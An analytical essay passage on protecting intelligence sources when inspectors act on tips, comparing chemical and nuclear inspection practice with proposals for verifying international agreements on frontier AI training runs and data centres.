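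Iran wanted something similar at the IAEA. In a March 2013 statement to the Board, it complained that there was "no accountability and compensation" when an allegation proved baseless, and suggested the chemical weapons treaty as a model. A reader quoted the statement in a comment at Arms Control Law.

A penalty for a false accusation is fair only if the accuser lied or was reckless. Curveball fooled officials who seem to have believed him, and a government that expects to be punished for an honest mistake will withhold doubtful tips, including true ones. To tell a lie from a mistake, the council would need to know what the accuser knew about its source, which is what the accuser wants to hide.

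An inspectorate can impose a milder penalty by itself, without a vote and without revealing any source. It can record how each government's tips turn out and give less weight to those from a government that is often wrong. Such a record would have been quite informative about the tips that UNMOVIC followed up in Iraq.

### Hiding a tip among random inspections

Inspectors could also conceal that they had a tip. If they regularly visit sites chosen at random, a state cannot be sure why they have come to a particular one. This also protects the accused, since a routine visit implies no accusation.

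The chemical weapons treaty nearly got a system that could have worked this way. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), draws lots to decide which ordinary chemical plants to visit. Under the treaty, the draw should take account of geography, the inspectorate's own information about each plant, and proposals from member states (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018, *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

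Switzerland and the United States suggested a points system for including those proposals. According to a diplomatic cable, US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), each government would have had 100 points to distribute among plants by any method it liked. The OPCW would have averaged the points and used them to adjust each plant's chance of selection. A government could have used secret intelligence to choose its plants without explaining its choices.

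The plan limited the influence of any one accuser. If 25 governments took part and only one nominated a plant, giving it all 100 of its points, the plant's average would be 4. The averaged points would not have counted fully until at least 25 governments had submitted nominations, to make it harder for a few to gang up on a country. Italy still feared that the system would politicise inspections.

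Member states never agreed on using governments' proposals to choose sites for inspection. From 2008 the OPCW used a selection method that left these proposals out, and it kept them out when it revised the method (OPCW, 2011). It was still using the revised version for inspections in 2022 (OPCW, 2023). The random draw is therefore well tested, but using it as cover for a tip has only been proposed.

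Random visits would also protect a source less than they seem to, because a guilty state knows which of its plants is breaking the rules. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) shows that the OPCW planned 169 visits in 2015 to a pool of 4,278 plants, so an average plant had about a 4% chance of a visit. Suppose a state is cheating at one plant and thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has told the inspectors. If inspectors then visit that plant, the state will have more reason to suspect a tip.

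| How inspectors choose | Chance of a visit with a tip | Chance of a visit without one | Chance that a tip prompted this visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always follow the tip | 100% | 4% | 74% |
| The tip only raises the plant's odds in the draw | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| They always follow the tip, and random visits are far more common | 100% | 25% | 31% |

In the first case, the state has good reason to start looking for a spy. Weighting the draw leaves the state much less certain that there is one, but inspectors would then have only a one-in-five chance of visiting the plant that year. Increasing the number of random visits hides the source even better without that drawback, but it would require about six times as many inspections.

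When the OPCW picks plants to inspect at random, it chooses only from those that states have declared. Random selection could therefore disguise a tip about a declared pesticide factory, but not one about an undeclared warehouse. To disguise a tip about somewhere like Turquzabad, inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared places at random, whereas the IAEA's Additional Protocol requires them to give written reasons for requesting access.

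## How would the dilemma arise in an agreement on AI?

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models) and for a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Days later the Lowy Institute commentary *AI needs trust* argued that AI arms control would fail unless governments could check that others were keeping their commitments.

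On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes to agree while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of its four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement leaves open who would appoint these experts and whether they could enter a data centre that nobody had declared. Britain wants this agreement before it passes its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

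So far, Burnham has described checks on developers who are already known and willing to cooperate. A government that suspected another of hiding a project would need something closer to weapons inspectors, and might well have heard of the project from a spy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, but leaves trial inspections of data centres to the last of five phases. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work together on verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, hope it would let the two countries cooperate on more of the risks they share.

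### What researchers would leave to spies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices that record the traffic between chips or measure things like their power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

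A government can collect intelligence without the other side's cooperation. But one drawback that Baker and colleagues list is that third parties find it hard to verify, which is essentially the source-protection dilemma.

One proposal for an AI agreement would leave the spying to governments, whose intelligence services have had decades to build their abilities. States already live with one another's spies, but an international agency with permission to spy would be a new risk to every member. UNSCOM's eavesdropping in Iraq is a good reason to accept this proposal.

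One suggestion is that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the rivalry between the United States and China, since each would want to catch the other cheating. That may reassure a third country as long as neither accuses the other. But if the United States accuses China, the third country has to decide whether the accusation is true, and the rivalry is a reason to doubt it.

An agreement could also try to depend less on tips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Tracking is easier because few companies make the chips, while detection may get harder if developers learn to spread one project across many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Most of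 the methods they survey need years of research first, but they think physical inspections can often stand in for technology that is not ready.

### A draft treaty and its problem with sources

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers want governments to halt work on AI that far surpasses humans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, while acknowledging that the political will for it does not exist. The treaty would limit training runs, the long computations that create or improve a model. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single calculations) and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about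 $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

Several of the draft's provisions concern intelligence and its sources.

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article II(17) | National technical means include satellite, aerial, signals and cyber collection |
| Article X(1) | Governments gather information with their own services; a division of the treaty's technical body receives it and must protect secrets |
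| Article X(2) | Whistleblowers and their families get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum; officials may reveal their identities only when strictly necessary |
| Article X(3) | Credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, if the Executive Council agrees by consensus; the accused state must give access within 24 hours and accept up to 20 inspections a year |
| Article X(4) | The United States and China each run their own verification, and the technical body gives them everything it receives or generates |
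| Article XI(1) | A government can raise a concern directly with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days |

The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as the model for these inspections, the accused state has no part in the decision.

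Article X(4) is worse for sources. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a secret Chinese project to the technical body. Article X(2) requires the body to protect the engineer's identity, but Article X(4) forbids it to "filter or withhold information" from the Chinese government. The drafters may have meant whistleblower protection to take priority, but the text does not settle this. Even with the name removed, the contents of the report could identify the engineer.

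An engineer who had read the treaty would probably go to a foreign government instead, as Article X(2) allows. That government would hesitate to tell the technical body, because anything it handed over would go to Beijing. Scher and colleagues recognise in their commentary that the body must convince intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal. They also mention the services' usual rule that nobody passes on shared information without the supplier's permission. The simplest fix would be to write that rule into Article X(4).

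Including cyber collection among national technical means may also cause trouble. The draft forbids governments to interfere with one another's national technical means when these comply with international law. Lawyers could argue for years about which hacking complies. Meanwhile, if a country's companies shut out foreign hackers, another government could accuse that country of breaking the treaty.

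### Files that anyone can copy or invent

Most of what an insider could hand over about a secret AI project would be digital files, such as code, messages and logs of training runs. People can copy these files without the owner noticing, and a skilled forger can fabricate them.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement that could reveal whether an AI system will cause harm.

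The difference is smaller when the question is whether someone carried out a training run. Inspectors also have experience with electronic files, which made up much of the evidence on Iran. In one respect a training run is easier to check than a letter, because inspectors can repeat part of it. If they have the code, the data and a saved copy of the half-trained model, they can run the next stretch of training on their own chips and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. Baker and colleagues consider this method promising but list code and data designed to defeat it among the unsolved problems.

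Even a perfect match would not establish where the training run took place or who was responsible. A forger with enough chips could train a real model and attribute it to a rival, and the files would then describe a run that did take place.

### A run that leaves nothing behind

Inspectors found processed uranium at Varamin some sixteen years after Iran had cleaned the site. After an illegal training run, however, a data centre's operator can send the model elsewhere, delete the files and put the same chips to ordinary use the next day.

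A country may not need long to exceed a treaty's computing limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days and 10,000 little more than a day. A country willing to break the treaty would probably want a much larger run, but it could pass the limit before a council had finished discussing the tip.

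Belfield's work supplies the main argument on the other side. Training the most advanced models requires huge, expensive buildings and a steady supply of chips that very few companies can make. Many steps in chip production involve only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

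The chips also remain after a training run ends. Under Article V of the draft treaty, keeping a large group of chips at an undeclared site is itself a violation, so inspectors who found such a group would not have to prove what the chips had been doing. Undeclared chips are therefore the nearest equivalent to the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors look for, although the owner can move the chips by truck.

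Belfield concedes that his case would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training over many sites. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a project would need only a twenty-seventh as many chips for the same result. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research, but a few researchers with ordinary computers are harder to find than a data centre.

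### A source who is easy to identify

A detailed tip about a secret AI project might have come from only a few people. A government hiding such a project would choose a smaller team than companies use for their open projects, and would watch it closely. For comparison, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, 85 of them in core roles, and 1,254 contributors to Google DeepMind's Gemini.

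Automation could shrink the team further. Burnham warned in November 2026 that AI development might be approaching a point where it involves "little or no human at all". Fewer people would then be able to report a violation, and each would fall under suspicion sooner.

However, a hidden data centre needs more than researchers, and Baker and colleagues include builders, maintenance workers, guards, chip suppliers and finance staff among those who could know about one. Any of them could have reported that a certain building contains undeclared chips, but only someone who had seen the training code could have quoted it. An accuser can therefore often protect its source by telling inspectors only about the building, whose address is what they need most at the start.

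### Inspectors among trade secrets

The most valuable thing at an AI site may be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas an inspector at a uranium plant can learn how the plant works but cannot take it away.

The owner is also likely to be a private company, so inspectors from the accusing country might see the secrets of a firm that competes with their own country's firms. Fujimoto and Benz, citing an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, identify private ownership as a difference from nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and their Article VII(5) would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security. But this gives a cheating government a reason to label its secret site sensitive.

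However, inspectors can learn a lot without opening any files, by counting chips, checking power meters and examining cables. Training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables are good evidence that a site is not training a large model. A treaty could also allow managed access, as the IAEA's Additional Protocol does.

Facilities are at risk of attack in both fields. Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips in declared facilities would make the chips easier to disable if a country kept violating the treaty. A government that admitted inspectors would have to consider, as Iran does, whether it was helping someone choose targets.

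### A tip about a data centre

Suppose an agreement like the draft is in force, but without the accused state's veto over inspections. An engineer tells a foreign intelligence service that a data centre is secretly training a powerful model, and hands over a page from the training log. The operator has declared the site's 8,000 H100 chips and says they only run an old chatbot. The foreign government could disclose what it knows in stages.

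| What the accuser discloses | What inspectors can check without the engineer | How a false tip could be misused |
|---|---|---|
| The site's name, perhaps among several | The register of chips, power records and suppliers' papers | To learn how much computing power a rival has |
| The suspected activity and rough dates | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' use | To get inspectors into the building |
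| How the operator is hiding the run | Cables, meters and interviews with staff | To direct inspectors towards a secret project that is legal |
| The page from the log | Whether it fits the records and saved models at the site | To make the operator reveal real code in its defence |

Given only the name, inspectors could start with records they already held, without the operator learning that it had been singled out. These records would seldom be enough. Scher and Thiergart, for example, doubt that inspectors could reliably tell from power use alone what chips are doing when a state is trying to disguise it.

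Knowing the dates would help inspectors far more. Over 30 days, 8,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-days of work (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). By Scher and colleagues' figures, a run that just reaches the legal limit needs about 11,700 chip-days, or 5% of the total. Baker and colleagues warn that outside measurements may not be precise enough to catch a small undeclared share, so inspectors checking a whole month could easily miss the run.

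The run would have used 73% of the chips' capacity over two days, so if the accuser named those days, the operator would struggle to explain the gap. But perhaps only a few people knew the exact days, and naming them could expose the source. If the accuser named only the week, more people could have been the source, and the run would still account for about 21% of that week's capacity. A run ten times larger would use almost half the month's capacity, so the accuser might not have to give dates at all.

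These checks work only if someone installed trustworthy meters before the tip and kept their readings safe. The draft treaty lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before access. That might prevent someone from trucking chips out, but not from deleting files.

Once inside, inspectors would want to talk to the engineer without revealing that they had a particular reason to. Baker and colleagues propose that staff regularly visit a nearby office that the inspectors have secured, and that every visit last the same length of time. The engineer could then confirm the tip during an ordinary appointment. The visits would have to be routine already, since the operator would infer from a sudden round of interviews that someone had talked. The draft treaty offers less protection, because Article IX lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews.

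The accuser should hand over the log page only if these checks leave the matter unsettled, because the page could identify the source. The operator's computers may have recorded who opened that file, and the operator may have given each employee a slightly different version. Inspectors could read the page privately and compare it with what they found at the site. When the accuser first reports the site, it could also give them a cryptographic hash of the page, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later use the hash to verify that the accuser had not adjusted the page to fit their findings, but not that the page was genuine to begin with.

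An accuser could also use a forged page to steal secrets. An innocent operator would be tempted to disprove it by showing inspectors its real code, which may be what the accuser wanted. The operator needs a way to show that its chips were doing legal work without revealing the details of that work. Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks on computers that both sides guard and letting inspectors take away little more than a hash. They also suggest that the two sides agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask employees. The operator could then learn from its staff if inspectors were trying to get trade secrets.

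The draft treaty has some protection against such abuse. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who may report to the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement. The limit of 20 inspections a year also makes it harder to search a rival's whole industry through repeated false alarms. But Article X(4) again weakens this protection, because it gives Washington and Beijing all inspection results. If either had made the false accusation, it would receive whatever the inspectors had written down.

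False tips could come from employees too. Baker and colleagues mention financial rewards as a way to encourage whistleblowers, and suggest paying only when someone has independently confirmed the allegation.

If the inspectors find that declared work cannot account for the chips' use, the operator has to explain the gap, and nobody needs to mention the engineer. If declared work does account for it, the tip may have been false, or the run may have been too small to measure or have taken place elsewhere. If the site had no reliable meters, the main evidence would be one page of a log that the operator calls a forgery, and the inspectors would have to judge it much as the IAEA judged the papers on Iran.
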